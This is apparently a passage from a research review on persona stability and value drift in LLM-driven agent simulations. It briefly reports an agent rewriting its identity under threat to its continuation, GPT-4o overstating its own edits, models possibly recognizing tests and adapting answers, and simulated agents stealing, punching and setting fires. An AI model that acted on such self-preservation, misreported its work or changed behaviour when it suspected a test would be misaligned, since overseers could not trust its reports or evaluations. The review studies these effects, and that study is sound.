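Scarcity is the most obvious explanation. An agent that repeatedly fails to find water has reason to question its methods, and perhaps its honesty about them. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which autonomous agents wake at intervals and read a diary left by their earlier selves. After the researchers lengthened the interval, one agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self to wake up. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a threat to an agent's continued existence can reorganize its self-description, but not as proof of a stable identity. This is a single case, with no matching agent whose interval stayed the same.

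MicroVerse can't isolate the effect of scarcity either, because water was scarce in every run. Comparing its three levels doesn't solve this, since harsher conditions also kill more agents before they can reflect. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) has a more suitable design because it includes scarce, moderate and abundant resources, but it examines agents' decisions rather than what they write about themselves.

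Alternatively, the underlying model's training may be influencing the character. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that training models to be safe makes their portrayals of villains less convincing. A ruthless character who adds rules against hurting people would fit that pattern.

The closest experiment to a MicroVerse without thirst or assigned characters is Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Six models wrote and revised their own standing instructions, starting from a blank page. In some runs they had no assigned goal, and in others Stroganov asked them to make themselves happier or better. They could test each draft in conversation and stop whenever they chose. Each model included honesty as a value in most of its nine runs, usually from the first version onward.

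In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5, made by the same company as MicroVerse's model, generated text questioning whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". This is very close to Hale's distinction between reorganization and actual change, although the runs involved no desert or water trader. The similarity suggests that some of Hale's self-criticism comes from the model family that played him. The comparison is imperfect because Stroganov did not test Claude Haiku 4.5, and because writing instructions for an AI assistant itself encourages mentions of honesty.

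Stroganov also found that models differ in how readily they revise themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72 percent of its own drafts and stopped within ten versions in every run. GPT-4o rejected under 4 percent, and in one run that he let continue, it reached 101 versions without stopping on its own. MicroVerse's low rate of revision may therefore be due to the model it used, and the same characters played by GPT-4o might rewrite themselves far more often.

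The prompt itself may lead agents to describe themselves as changed. It includes both an original self and a current self, says that an agent may come to see things differently, and ends its standing instructions with "become whoever you become". Li and colleagues' side-by-side questionnaires had a similar problem. The reflection prompt in MicroVerse also discourages needless revision, which may be why so few agents revised anything. But once an agent has decided to revise, the two versions side by side still suggest that it has changed.

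Other experiments make this explanation plausible. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested whether model-driven agents reproduce classic findings in psychology, found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models may recognize a test, infer its purpose and adapt their answers. MicroVerse tells its agents that they are not playing a part and that nothing is a test, but this assurance may not work.

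These explanations could all be true at once. Ng and colleagues list several comparisons that would help to separate them:

| Missing comparison | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| The same world with plenty of water | If promises about self-deception are just as common, scarcity is not needed to produce them |
| Agents without an assigned character | If they write the same promises, the characters' own histories are not the source |
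| A reflection prompt without the original profile | If agents revise less, or describe less growth, showing both profiles had encouraged it |
| Repeated runs of each condition | The spread of results would show how much is chance |

Comparing these agents with one that has no character would not by itself prove that training was responsible, because that agent would still be in a desert full of moral dilemmas. The researchers would also have to change the setting and the wording of the prompt. Scarcity currently looks like the weakest explanation for the theme of self-deception, because similar language appeared in Stroganov's experiment without scarcity. There is too little evidence to favor any explanation for the few protective rules that ruthless agents added.

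### The dead cannot change their minds

An agent has to live long enough to reflect, and survival in the pilot was very uneven. Mire survived four of nine runs, or 44 percent, while about 5 percent of agents in the two helpful groups survived. The helpful agents therefore had fewer chances to revise themselves late in a run. Mire's ruthlessness may not explain the difference, since Mire is a single character with its own starting place and series of actions.

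Suppose thirst makes generous agents more selfish after 100 turns, but most of them give their water away and die by turn 50. Most of their final profiles would still be generous, so as a group they would look more stable than the ruthless agents, who lived long enough to change.

Scheduled snapshots don't remove this problem, because they record what an agent last believed before it died but not what it would have believed later. Deaths probably affected even the short runs of the threshold study. If all 75 agents had lived to turn 40, a snapshot every five turns would have produced 600 records, but Ng and colleagues report 452.

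One remedy would be to compare agents only up to a turn that nearly all of them reach. Another would be to prompt agents to reflect at fixed times, however eventful their lives had been. Neither would show what happens to values after prolonged hardship unless the researchers also kept the agents alive.

### A new rule and new behavior

Editing a profile can greatly change an agent's behavior. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a GPT-4.1-mini assistant a self-description that emphasized care and uncertainty, then replaced it with one that emphasized quick decisions. Another model rated how strongly the assistant's answers to five ambiguous work problems showed the decisive style. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0.

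Tallam then let the assistant accumulate memories under the new description before restoring the old one. The rating fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Comparing only the descriptions would have shown no change, but the assistant still behaved more like its edited version than its original one. The test covered only five problems and one model, too few to measure the effect reliably, but it shows that behavior can stay changed after a profile returns to its original state.

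Edits can also have no visible effect. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and generated an answer to the same question before and after each one. He then asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer without telling it which was which. In all 20 cases its choice changed when he swapped the order of the answers, so it had no reliable preference. GPT-4o had described one of its edits as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels. The test only compared the quality of the answers, so it might have missed a difference in tone.

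In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave programming agents short statements of values favoring, for example, openness to change or caution and tradition. When the statements were fixed, agents assigned openness wrote better-performing programs than those assigned caution. When agents could revise their values, the gap narrowed because the best performers got worse and the worst got better. This convergence in test scores does not show that the agents' values converged, since agents with different values can write equally good programs.

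In MicroVerse an edit might have less effect than in Tallam's experiment, because the original profile stays in the prompt. If Hale wrote that he now cared about the poor, the prompt would still describe him as allergic to charity on every turn. It would take a test to find out which description had more influence on his next action.

Some of the rules can't be tested in this world. Vell can't break her rule against killing a child, because none of the 25 characters is a child. Another ruthless agent, Skarn, vows not to torture anyone, but torture isn't among the eight actions, and neither is poisoning a well. A researcher who counted violations would find none for any of these rules.

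Other rules are easy to check. Senne's rule is that she will not sell a false map, and agents can attach a location to a message, so the software's records would show whether her directions were true. If a ruthless agent adds a rule against preying on people, a researcher could compare how often it attacked when a neighbor was within reach, before and after the revision. Thirst could also change that rate, and the game makes an attack more likely to succeed when the attacker has more water than the victim. So the fairest comparison would be with agents who had similar water reserves and the same opportunities but had not changed their profiles.

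## Did characters stay consistent in towns of thousands?

It is hard to find two agents in closely matching circumstances in a population of 25, but a population of thousands should contain many. Researchers have mostly used large populations to study other things, such as whether agents divide up work, spread an opinion or reproduce the price swings of a real market. The main exception is AIvilization, an online world that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aivilization v0*. Its software repeatedly had a language model revise each resident's self-description, and later versions shared little distinctive wording with early ones. It is less clear how much the characters themselves changed, because the analysis compared strings of letters, not meaning or conduct.

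Van Duijn and colleagues describe a large simulation as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behavior. In OASIS, a social-media simulation with up to a million agents, only some agents are active at any time, and some of their actions involve no call to a language model. A resident of a very large town may therefore have a less developed character to keep consistent than John Lin had in Smallville.

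### Roles and friendships in Project Sid

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) placed groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. Each agent's architecture, PIANO, runs about ten modules at once, including memory, goal-setting, speech and movement. The modules work at different speeds and share a record of the agent's current state.

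Modules that run in parallel can contradict each other. In Altera's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, and her speech module has her agree while her action module sends her off exploring. PIANO reduces such conflicts with a central module that receives a filtered selection of the agent's state, makes the main decisions and passes them to the other modules. Altera calls the result coherence, meaning that an agent's words and actions fit together at a given moment. An agent can be coherent in this sense without staying the same character, as Abby would be if she kept her promises but became much grumpier from one day to the next.

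Altera's main experiments with groups varied in size and length:

| Experiment | Agents | Length | What Altera measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 30 | 20 minutes | The occupation suggested by each agent's recent goals |
| Friendships | 50 | Over 4 hours, or 12 game days | How agents felt about one another |
| Taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | The share of its belongings each agent paid |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | Keywords in the agents' goals and speech |

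Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game server, and some agents sometimes stopped responding. Altera therefore analyzed a single run with 500 agents, so the larger runs provide no evidence about whether characters stayed consistent.

In the roles experiment, all 30 agents started with the same personality and the same goal of running an efficient village. The model wrote each agent a new goal every 5 to 10 seconds. Afterwards, GPT-4o labeled each agent's occupation based on a moving window of these goals. The agents became farmers, miners, guards and so on, and most kept their roles for the rest of the run. Their actions matched their roles, as when farmers gathered seeds and artists picked flowers. When Altera removed the module that tracks what other agents are doing, roles became more alike and did not last.

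So characters that started out identical took on different roles and kept them, at least for 20 minutes. This was partly because the prompt for each new goal included the current one, which gave a farmer a reason to keep farming. The moving windows also made roles look steadier than they were, because neighboring windows contain many of the same goals. But Altera used the same windows for the version without the module, where roles did not last, so the overlap can't explain the whole result. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the training data of models used in large simulations probably contain many descriptions of such roles. Once an agent becomes a farmer, it can draw on what the model learned in training about farmers.

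The friendship experiment is more informative about seed personalities, because its 50 agents started with different ones. By the end, fewer agents had formed a relationship with the introverts than with the extraverts. Altera also scored how likable each agent's description made it sound and compared that score with the other agents' opinions of it. For the 31 agents that at least five others knew, the correlation was 0.81. An agent whose description was one point more likable on a ten-point scale scored about 0.37 points higher in other agents' opinions.

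The agents' opinions of each other matched the personality descriptions more closely the longer they interacted. The match would probably have weakened if everyone had become equally pleasant over the 12 game days. This is the best sign in Project Sid that seed personalities persisted, but it is indirect, since an agent's opinion of a neighbor may rest partly on impressions from the first day.

### When conduct changes and character doesn't

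In the tax experiment, the law required 25 agents to put 20 percent of their belongings into community chests, and on average they paid about that much. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the agents voted to lower the rate to between 5 and 10 percent and then paid 9 percent.

The agents put less into the chests after the vote, but they obeyed the law both before and after it. In a control experiment, Altera kept the law fixed whatever the agents said about it, and payments stayed the same. The drop in payments therefore followed from the new law, and doesn't show that any agent had become less generous or otherwise changed in character.

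The religion experiment has a different problem, in that its count of converts could never fall. Twenty priests tried to convert the other agents to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent could move up this scale but never down, and the number of converts rose throughout the run. An agent that complained about hearing too much of the Spaghetti Monster would also have counted as a permanent convert.

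The result shows that religious vocabulary spread, which is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. Altera's meme counts are similarly limited. Environmental themes were popular in the town of Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, but town totals don't show whether the same residents kept playing pranks.

### Fixed profiles and changing moods in AgentSociety

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a city of more than 10,000 residents with jobs, savings, public transport and social networks. Each resident had about 500 interactions a day with other residents or its surroundings. At that rate, the 5 million interactions reported cover about one day per resident, which leaves little time for characters to drift at full scale.

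Each resident's memory has three parts. The first is a profile, which contains personality and facts such as age and education. The software keeps the profile constant. The second is a status, which holds things that change, such as money and current needs. The third is a pair of linked timelines, one for events and one for the resident's thoughts about them. If a resident misses a bus, the first timeline records that and the second might record that she was annoyed.

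Her feelings and needs then influence what she does. The model rates six emotions, including joy and anger, from 0 to 10. It also picks a word and writes a thought to describe her state. Her needs range from food to personal growth, and the software ranks them by urgency before the model makes a plan. The model also updates her attitudes, which are ratings from 0 to 10 of how strongly she supports or opposes something.

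Residents' attitudes are better evidence of drift than their profiles, which are fixed like Eddy Lin's adjectives, or their emotions, which are supposed to change within hours. If a resident's support for a climate policy fell from 8 to 3 after a week of hostile messages and stayed there, her stated values would have changed even though her profile hadn't. The software stores these ratings, so a researcher could plot them for each resident. But the main experiments are about social issues such as polarization, basic income and hurricanes, and Piao and colleagues judge them mainly by how well the outcomes match findings about real societies.

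Some of the residents' habits don't come from a language model at all. The model decides what kind of place a resident wants to visit, and the software sets how far the resident can reasonably travel. A formula then chooses the place:

probability of place j = (attractiveness of j / distance to j^β) / (sum of the same quantity for all available places)

The exponent β determines how strongly distance discourages residents from visiting a place. Suppose John Lin lived in this city and chose between two equally attractive cafes, one a kilometer away and the other two kilometers away. If β were 2, he would go to the nearer one 80 percent of the time. The formula has no term for past visits, so this would be true even if he had eaten lunch at the farther one every day for years. It can produce a realistic flow of customers across the city without giving any of them a favorite cafe.

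Piao and colleagues' comparison of simulators includes a study of agents built from interviews with about 1,000 real people, but that study did not simulate a town or the passage of days.

### The revisable portrait in AIvilization

AIvilization opened to the public in late August 2025. Users create agents that need food and sleep, can study, and compete for jobs ranging from cleaner to chief executive. A user can give an agent a long-term goal, tell it to do something immediately, or chat with it. The researchers' logs contain the profile histories of 26,434 characters.

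An agent's short-term memory records which recent actions worked, which failed and why. For example, one agent couldn't make a copper ingot because it had ore but no wood. These records help the agent make its next plan but do not directly change its identity.

Long-term memory includes the agent's impressions of its friends and a "portrait", which is a profile with six fields. The example that Fan and colleagues print covers five of them:

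| Field | What the example says, in brief |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Efficiency matters most, but cooperation and flexibility matter more than before |
| Values | Efficiency combined with cooperation, and results that benefit both sides |
| Personality | The Myers-Briggs type INTJ, with less desire for control and more trust in the team |
| Mood | Mostly rational, and more patient when things change |
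| Habits | Buys fish when hungry and studies after work |

The sixth field is a diary, which connects events to later changes in the portrait. After a meaningful experience, the software gives the model the current portrait, recent actions, summaries of social contacts and diary material, and the model revises the portrait. The new portrait influences which goals the agent pursues.

This resembles the loop that could turn John into a gardener, but with less to preserve the starting character. In MicroVerse, the original profile stays in the prompt, but Fan and colleagues don't list it among the materials used to revise a portrait, so each new portrait apparently starts from the previous one. If a revision drops a trait, the model may have nothing to restore it from.

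The example agent's habits fit its recent successful actions, which include buying fish and studying. Its personality field, which describes a former loner who has learned to trust the team, is harder to check because Fan and colleagues don't publish an earlier portrait or a record of how the agent used to treat others. The agent may have become more cooperative, or the model may have written a story of personal growth around a few successful joint projects.

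### How the researchers compared portraits

Fan and colleagues analyzed 484,823 transitions, each from one saved portrait to the next. The analysis covered 13,173 agents with at least eight portraits, or about half of the characters in the logs. They measured similarity as follows:

1. They joined the six fields of each portrait into one text.
2. They counted sequences of two and three characters, such as "tr" and "tru" in "trust", using at most 5,000 different sequences.
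3. They gave more weight to sequences that were frequent in a portrait but uncommon in the same agent's other portraits. This method is called TF-IDF.
4. They took the cosine of the angle between two portraits' lists of weighted counts, as Smallville does with embeddings. A value of 1 means the same mix of sequences, and 0 means that the portraits have no sequences in common.

Similarity fell steadily as portraits got further apart:

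| Portraits compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Next portrait | 0.238 |
| Two later | 0.159 |
| Three later | 0.123 |
| Four later | 0.103 |

They then compared each portrait with the two that followed it. The portrait was more similar to the first than to the second in 82.7 percent of 473,018 comparisons, with an average difference in similarity of 0.092. They call the portraits locally coherent in this sense.

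The word suggests stability, but being stable doesn't raise an agent's score on this test. If a portrait never changed, it would be equally similar to every later version, so the difference would be zero. The difference would also average about zero if an agent's character stayed the same but the model reworded its description at random each time. The difference is positive when wording carries over to the next portrait and then gradually disappears, so an agent that steadily turned from a loner into a team player would score well.

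The results show that successive portraits were connected, so the model wasn't inventing a new person each time. Change also accumulated in at least part of the text.

### Small steps and large changes

Even small changes to an agent's description can add up until the latest version contradicts the first. For example, an agent might start out preferring to work alone, then work alone but accept help, then accept help and sometimes offer it, then enjoy working with others, and finally dislike working alone.

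The same thing can happen with cosine similarity. If each revision turned a portrait by 10 degrees, always in the same direction, neighboring portraits would have a similarity of 0.985. After nine revisions, the portrait would be 90 degrees from the starting one, and the similarity between them would be zero. As with the daily trait scores in *Evolving Agents*, revisions that only went back and forth would produce the same similarity between neighbors.

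In AIvilization, the steps between portraits were already large, since a similarity of 0.238 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. Fan and colleagues also measured cumulative change by comparing the average of an agent's first three portraits with the average of its last three. The mean distance was 0.891 out of a possible 1, which is a similarity of 0.109. They describe this as an identity that "evolves without being rewritten". The agents' characters may have survived, but the distance measure doesn't support the claim that they weren't rewritten.

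It doesn't show that nine-tenths of each portrait disappeared either. The weighting was specific to each agent, so it gave the least weight to whatever never changed about that agent. In a common version of TF-IDF, the weight of a sequence is

weight = 1 + ln((1 + number of portraits) / (1 + number of portraits that contain the sequence))

The average agent in the analysis had about 38 portraits. A sequence that appeared in all of them would get a weight of 1, and one that appeared in a single portrait would get 3.97. Suppose that two-thirds of the sequences in each portrait never changed, while the other third were new every time. If each appeared once per portrait, the similarity between any two portraits would be

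(2/3 × 1²) / (2/3 × 1² + 1/3 × 3.97²) ≈ 0.11

A portrait can therefore score close to the lowest in the table even if most of its text is kept. Real portraits are messier than this, and one with only new wording would also score low. The gradual decline shows that some wording was replaced over several revisions, but not how much of the portrait was replaced.

### Which parts changed?

The researchers combined the six fields before comparing portraits, so the analysis doesn't show which field changed most. Mood and diary would probably change often even in someone with a stable character. If the diary was long, new events could account for much of the difference between two portraits while the agent's values stayed the same. Scoring each field separately would help a great deal.

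Comparing sequences of letters also misses meaning. "Trusts the team" shares few sequences with "relies on colleagues", which describes much the same attitude, but many with "distrusts the team", which means the opposite. A reader, or a language model shown only one portrait at a time, could instead rate each portrait on a fixed set of qualities, such as cooperativeness and patience.

Two more comparisons would make the existing scores easier to interpret. The researchers could have the model repeat the same revision several times from identical materials, which would show how much of the difference between portraits is random wording. They could also compare an agent's late portraits with its own early ones and with other agents' early ones, using the same weights for every agent. If a late portrait was no closer to the agent's own starting portrait than to another agent's, it would be hard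 to argue that the character had stayed the same.

The portrait analysis doesn't cover what agents did, though AIvilization records their trades, jobs and study. A separate experiment tested each version of the planning software with 80 agents, five of each of the 16 Myers-Briggs types. All the agents had the same tasks, such as making computer chips or earning money. Fan and colleagues report the results by software version and don't compare the personality types. That comparison could have shown whether an agent's stated personality affected what it did.

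### Does human steering change a portrait?

Drift is harder to judge because users ask for some of the changes, for example by telling a quiet agent to become a chief executive.

Fan and colleagues compared periods in which an agent received messages with periods in which the same agent received none. They adjusted for the game day, the time between portraits and how far along the agent was in its history. Successive portraits were 0.0030 farther apart when the agent received at least one message, and 0.0084 farther apart when it received eight or more. These differences are about 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the average distance, which was about 0.762.

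They also looked at the three kinds of message separately. Only daily prompts, which set an agent's broader aims, were clearly associated with larger revisions. The estimates for commands and chat were also positive, but too uncertain to count as evidence.

The researchers did not assign messages at random. A user may be more likely to write when an agent has just lost its job or made a fortune, and such an event might cause a larger revision even without a message. Comparing each agent with itself removes lasting differences between agents, but it doesn't remove the effect of these events. Fan and colleagues therefore call the result an association and propose experiments with deliberate interventions as a next step. They could, for example, randomly choose which agents receive a particular suggestion and then check whether it appears in the agents' portraits and behavior.

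The small numbers don't show that users have little influence, either. The measure adds up all differences in wording, and most portraits change a lot between versions even without any message. If a user persuaded an agent to give up trading for study, that might change only a sentence or two of the portrait and hardly alter the total distance. The analysis also ignores the direction of the change, so it can't show whether agents became what their users wanted.

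### Stable crowds and changing residents

Parts of AIvilization's economy were very steady while its portraits were changing. In one week of September 2025, the price of fish stayed between 304.398 and 304.808 coins. A crowd's behavior can be almost constant while its members change, because their changes may cancel each other out.

Suppose 60 residents of a town of 100 support a new park and 40 oppose it. Over the next month, all 40 opponents become supporters and 40 of the original supporters become opponents. Eighty people have changed their minds, but a poll would still find 60 in favor and 40 against. Support could also rise without anyone changing their mind, if new residents who favor the park moved in.

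Alisch and colleagues collected data on both the group and the individual agents. Their network of 50 agents shrank over time until mostly lasting pairs were still talking. A network can shrink this way whether or not its members' personalities change, so the tests on frozen copies of each agent provide separate information.

Much larger populations give even steadier totals. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, present a simulator called Light Society and report that "individual variability diminishes as populations grow". This finding is about the totals, not about whether individual agents become more alike or more consistent.

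The finding comes from a game in which an agent with $10 decides how much to send to a stranger. The software triples the amount, and the stranger decides how much to return. Guan and colleagues compared the average amounts that younger and older agents sent, in populations of different sizes. With more agents, the averages varied less between repeated trials and the confidence intervals became narrower.

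That is how averages normally behave. If s is the standard deviation of the amounts that individuals send, the uncertainty of the average for n agents is

standard error = s / √n

If s, the standard deviation among agents, is $2, the standard error of their average is 20 cents for 100 agents and 2 cents for 10,000, but individual agents vary just as much in both cases. The experiment did not follow agents over time, so it can't show whether any of them became more consistent.

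The billion agents belong to a separate experiment on how opinions spread, and their characters are very simple. They share 10,000 profiles, or about 100,000 agents to a profile. Each agent agrees with a statement, disagrees or is neutral. When one agent tries to influence another, the software uses only their profiles and current opinions to look up the outcome in a table. The agents don't remember earlier conversations.

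The share of agents holding each opinion was nearly identical across five runs of 100 rounds, with a relative spread of at most 0.006 percent. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the shares settled into narrow bands. Individual agents could still have been moving between agreement and neutrality, as long as about equal numbers went each way.

Two smaller experiments with the same simulator come closer to a town with memory. In one, 150 agents spent seven days discussing whether people could build a city on Mars within 50 years. Each agent kept its recent conversations and wrote a summary every day. The overall diversity of their opinions, measured by the meaning of the text, fell by 36 percent. The two initial camps moved closer together, but opinions within each camp spread to between two and three times their original range. Guan and colleagues interpret this as agreement on the conclusion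 with more varied reasons for it. Partial convergence of opinions on one topic doesn't show that the agents' personalities converged.

The other experiment kept the population at 1,000 and varied how many contacts the agents had. Over 20 simulated days, the spread of opinions stayed about the same when agents had six contacts or fewer on average. When they had about 54 contacts each, their opinions became more alike and more skeptical. Convergence, at least of opinions, may therefore depend more on how many contacts residents have than on the size of the town.

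*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed individuals more closely than most large simulations. It gave agents cultural backgrounds based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and had them repeatedly discuss questions of value. After each discussion, an agent updated a memory that included how the conversation seemed to have affected its values. With every model tested, fewer than 7 percent of the agents showed substantial drift over their series of conversations.

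That looks reassuring next to AIvilization's portraits, but the paper's main concern, as its title suggests, is that agents may not start with the values of their assigned culture. An agent meant to be a devout traditionalist might express the underlying model's moderate views from its first conversation. If the agents around it did the same, it would hear little that might change those views, and its drift score would stay low because it had never been the intended character.

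## Do other agents or the underlying model change a character?

An agent that never expressed its intended views because of its underlying model can look the same by the end of a simulation as one that other agents persuaded to drop them. A character's departure from its seed description has at least four proposed causes, and each needs a different test.

| Proposed cause | What might happen to John Lin | How to test it |
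|---|---|---|
| Influence in conversation | He takes up gardening because Sam keeps talking about it | Give copies of John different neighbors |
| Echoing, in which a speaker takes on its partner's role | A customer asks him for advice, and he starts talking like the customer | Keep the words of the dialogue and change only how the software marks who said them |
| The manner instilled by training | He grows more polite and agreeable whoever he meets | Keep the town the same and have a differently trained model play John |
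| Fading of the persona text | He sounds less like himself as the prompt gets longer | Lengthen the prompt with text that could not persuade him of anything |

Training could explain several changes described earlier, including Isabella's readiness to agree, the fall in neuroticism in *Evolving Agents* and the ruthless agents' new rules against harming others. The researchers did not test this in any of those cases by changing only the model.

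The fading explanation fits a single long chat better than a town. In a chat, the persona text stays the same length while the conversation after it keeps growing. Smallville's software builds a new prompt for each call to the model, so John's summary description should take up about the same share of the prompt on the second day as on the first.

### When a speaker takes the other's part

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied echoing in conversations between two agents, without a town or a memory stream. One agent, the Client, has a persona with an age, a job, a city, a mood and a problem to discuss. The other, the Responder, has instructions to chat like an ordinary person and not to lecture or act as a therapist.

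In one conversation, the Client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning and asks how to simplify it. The Responder suggests starting with the basics. In its next line, the Client asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" By the end, the Client promises to be there for the Responder, who thanks it for the support.

Luo and Laban suspect that the labels on the messages are part of the cause. Chat models learn to write the assistant's messages in dialogues where each message has a label, usually "user" or "assistant". When two agents share one labeled transcript, the labels can be wrong for one of them. The Client's prompt may present the Responder's advice as the Client's own, and the model playing the Client then continues to give advice.

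Their remedy is called egocentric context projection. The software stores each line under the name of whoever said it. Before each call, it relabels the whole conversation from the point of view of the agent about to speak:

| Line spoken by | Label in the Client's prompt | Label in the Responder's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Client | SELF | PARTNER |
| Responder | PARTNER | SELF |

The words and their order stay the same. Without the relabeling, human annotators found at least one case of echoing in these shares of conversations:

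| Model playing the Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the relabeling, they found none for any of the nine pairs. A language model acting as judge still flagged between 3 and 24 percent of the relabeled conversations, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero. The judge's figures fell for eight of the nine pairs, most of all for two copies of GPT-4o-mini, from 76 to 7 percent. The figure rose for the remaining pair, with DeepSeek as Client and GPT-4o-mini as Responder.

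### What the relabeling implies about cause

Luo and Laban offer three hypotheses. The first is the confusion over labels. The second is that training rewards models for cooperating and making suggestions, and rarely teaches them to play someone who needs help or pushes back, so a model playing a client tends to "snap back" into the assistant's manner. The third is a feedback loop, in which one speaker's slip becomes part of the conversation and makes the other more likely to slip too.

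The relabeling removed most or all of the echoing without changing the model's weights, so most of the echoing depended on the wrong labels, at least in these conversations. Training probably still matters, because with the same faulty labels, GPT-4o-mini echoed in more than half of its conversations with every partner, while Qwen-Plus echoed in at most a third with any partner. The shift in the budget example, from seeking help to giving it, is also in the direction the second hypothesis predicts.

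The feedback loop is harder to judge from this experiment. Once the Client slips, the Responder replies to different words, so the two versions of a conversation soon have little in common. A researcher could isolate the loop by giving the Client a fixed set of Responder lines that stay the same even when the Client slips. If the Client slipped once and recovered with the fixed lines, but kept slipping with a live Responder, feedback would be the likely reason.

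Echoing also occurs between different models. Same-model pairs echoed in 47 percent of conversations on average, compared with 33 percent for mixed pairs. Qwen-Plus echoed more with DeepSeek than with its own copy, but with only 50 conversations checked per pair, that gap could be chance.

A second test measured drift in the Client's answers about itself. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, the Client answered questions about what principles guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. It answered in separate calls, so the answers did not enter the conversation. The drift score for each later answer was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the first answer.

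Across three models and three questions, relabeling lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The reduction for DeepSeek's answers about motivation was too small to distinguish from chance. Drift still built up during the conversations, so the labels explain most of the role-swapping but only part of the gradual change in how a character describes itself.

This limits what echoing can explain in a town. Software that prints each line under a character's name, as in a play script, should already avoid most of the confusion over labels. And a resident who picks up a neighbor's hobby but still speaks as herself hasn't echoed in this sense.

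### Do personas decay toward an average?

A common worry is that characters played by one model all gradually turn into the same bland person. Luo and Laban designed their question about motivation partly to catch this, since a persona might converge on "generic or socially normative motivations". But their score measures only how far each persona has moved from its own first answer, so it can't show whether the personas have become more alike.

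To distinguish decay toward the model's default from the influence of other agents, a researcher would have to compare the personas at every stage with one another and with the same model answering without a persona. Decay would bring the personas closer both to one another and to the default. If they came closer together but stayed just as far from the default, the agents' influence on one another in conversation would be a better explanation.

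Luo and Laban compared personas in a larger set of conversations, though not over time. For each conversation, they used only the Client's lines to find the most similar other conversation, then checked whether it had the same persona. When GPT-4o-mini played the Client, the personas matched 96 percent of the time with another GPT-4o-mini as the Responder, but only 50 percent of the time with DeepSeek. Random guessing would have been right about 2 percent of the time. Evidently, the Responder affected what these Clients said, and DeepSeek made the same persona much less recognizable from one conversation to the next.

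The other two models were right between 92 and 99 percent of the time with every partner, so the partner's effect depended on which model played the character. These figures partly reflect subject matter, because each persona came with its own problem. A Client who always asks about retirement is easy to recognize even if its personality varies.

### The same ten characters on different models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tried something close to the test for the influence of training. They work for Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents. They ran five copies of a town that were meant to differ only in the underlying model. Each copy began with the same ten characters, rules and resources and was planned to run for 15 days of real time.

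The characters have roles such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and community anchor. They can visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, which let them vote, write blog posts, hug, steal or set fire to a building. They need credits to restore their energy, and they die if their energy runs out. A proposal needs 70 percent approval, and a vote can permanently remove a character. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each played all ten characters in a separate town. In the fifth town, Claude and GPT-5-mini each played two characters, and Gemini and Grok each played three.

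Most of the following results come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report of May 2026. The number of survivors in the Gemini town and the absence of votes in the GPT-5-mini town come from Akkil and colleagues. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
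| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 55–85% in favor |
| Grok | 183 in about 4 days | 0 | 55–85% in favor |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within 7 days | None |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 55–85% in favor |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, and Gemini's total was much higher because its town lasted longer. The GPT-5-mini residents were peaceful, but they died because they didn't do what was necessary to survive.

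### One role, different conduct

Flora is the resource strategist, and her role description tells her to make inaction expensive and reward impact. According to the logs, when Claude played her, she proposed a tax on stagnant residents on the first day, and the town passed it. When Grok played her, she told Anchor on the first day that "tax evaders pay first" and stole Anchor's credits five minutes later.

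Anchor, the conflict mediator, has instructions to treat complacency as the enemy. In the Claude town, Anchor proposed that all public research claims be testable. In the Grok town, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, who punched back while shouting about punching out the complacency.

In these excerpts, the role determined what a character cared about, and the model determined how the character acted on it. Flora's stated values make her recognizably the same strategist in both towns, but she behaves completely differently toward her neighbors. Akkil and colleagues chose the excerpts as illustrations, so the excerpts don't show how often a role carried over in this way.

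The prompts make the difference in conduct less surprising. Residents have a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to restore it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One model may treat this wording as a law to obey, and another as an invitation to play a villain in a game. The crime figures don't show whether the models differ in their values or in how they interpreted the assignment.

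The towns differed slightly in their prompts as well as in their models, because each prompt tells the resident which model powers its brain. A model that has read a lot about Claude or Grok might act partly on that name's reputation. Leaving out the line, or giving some residents the wrong name, would show whether it had any effect.

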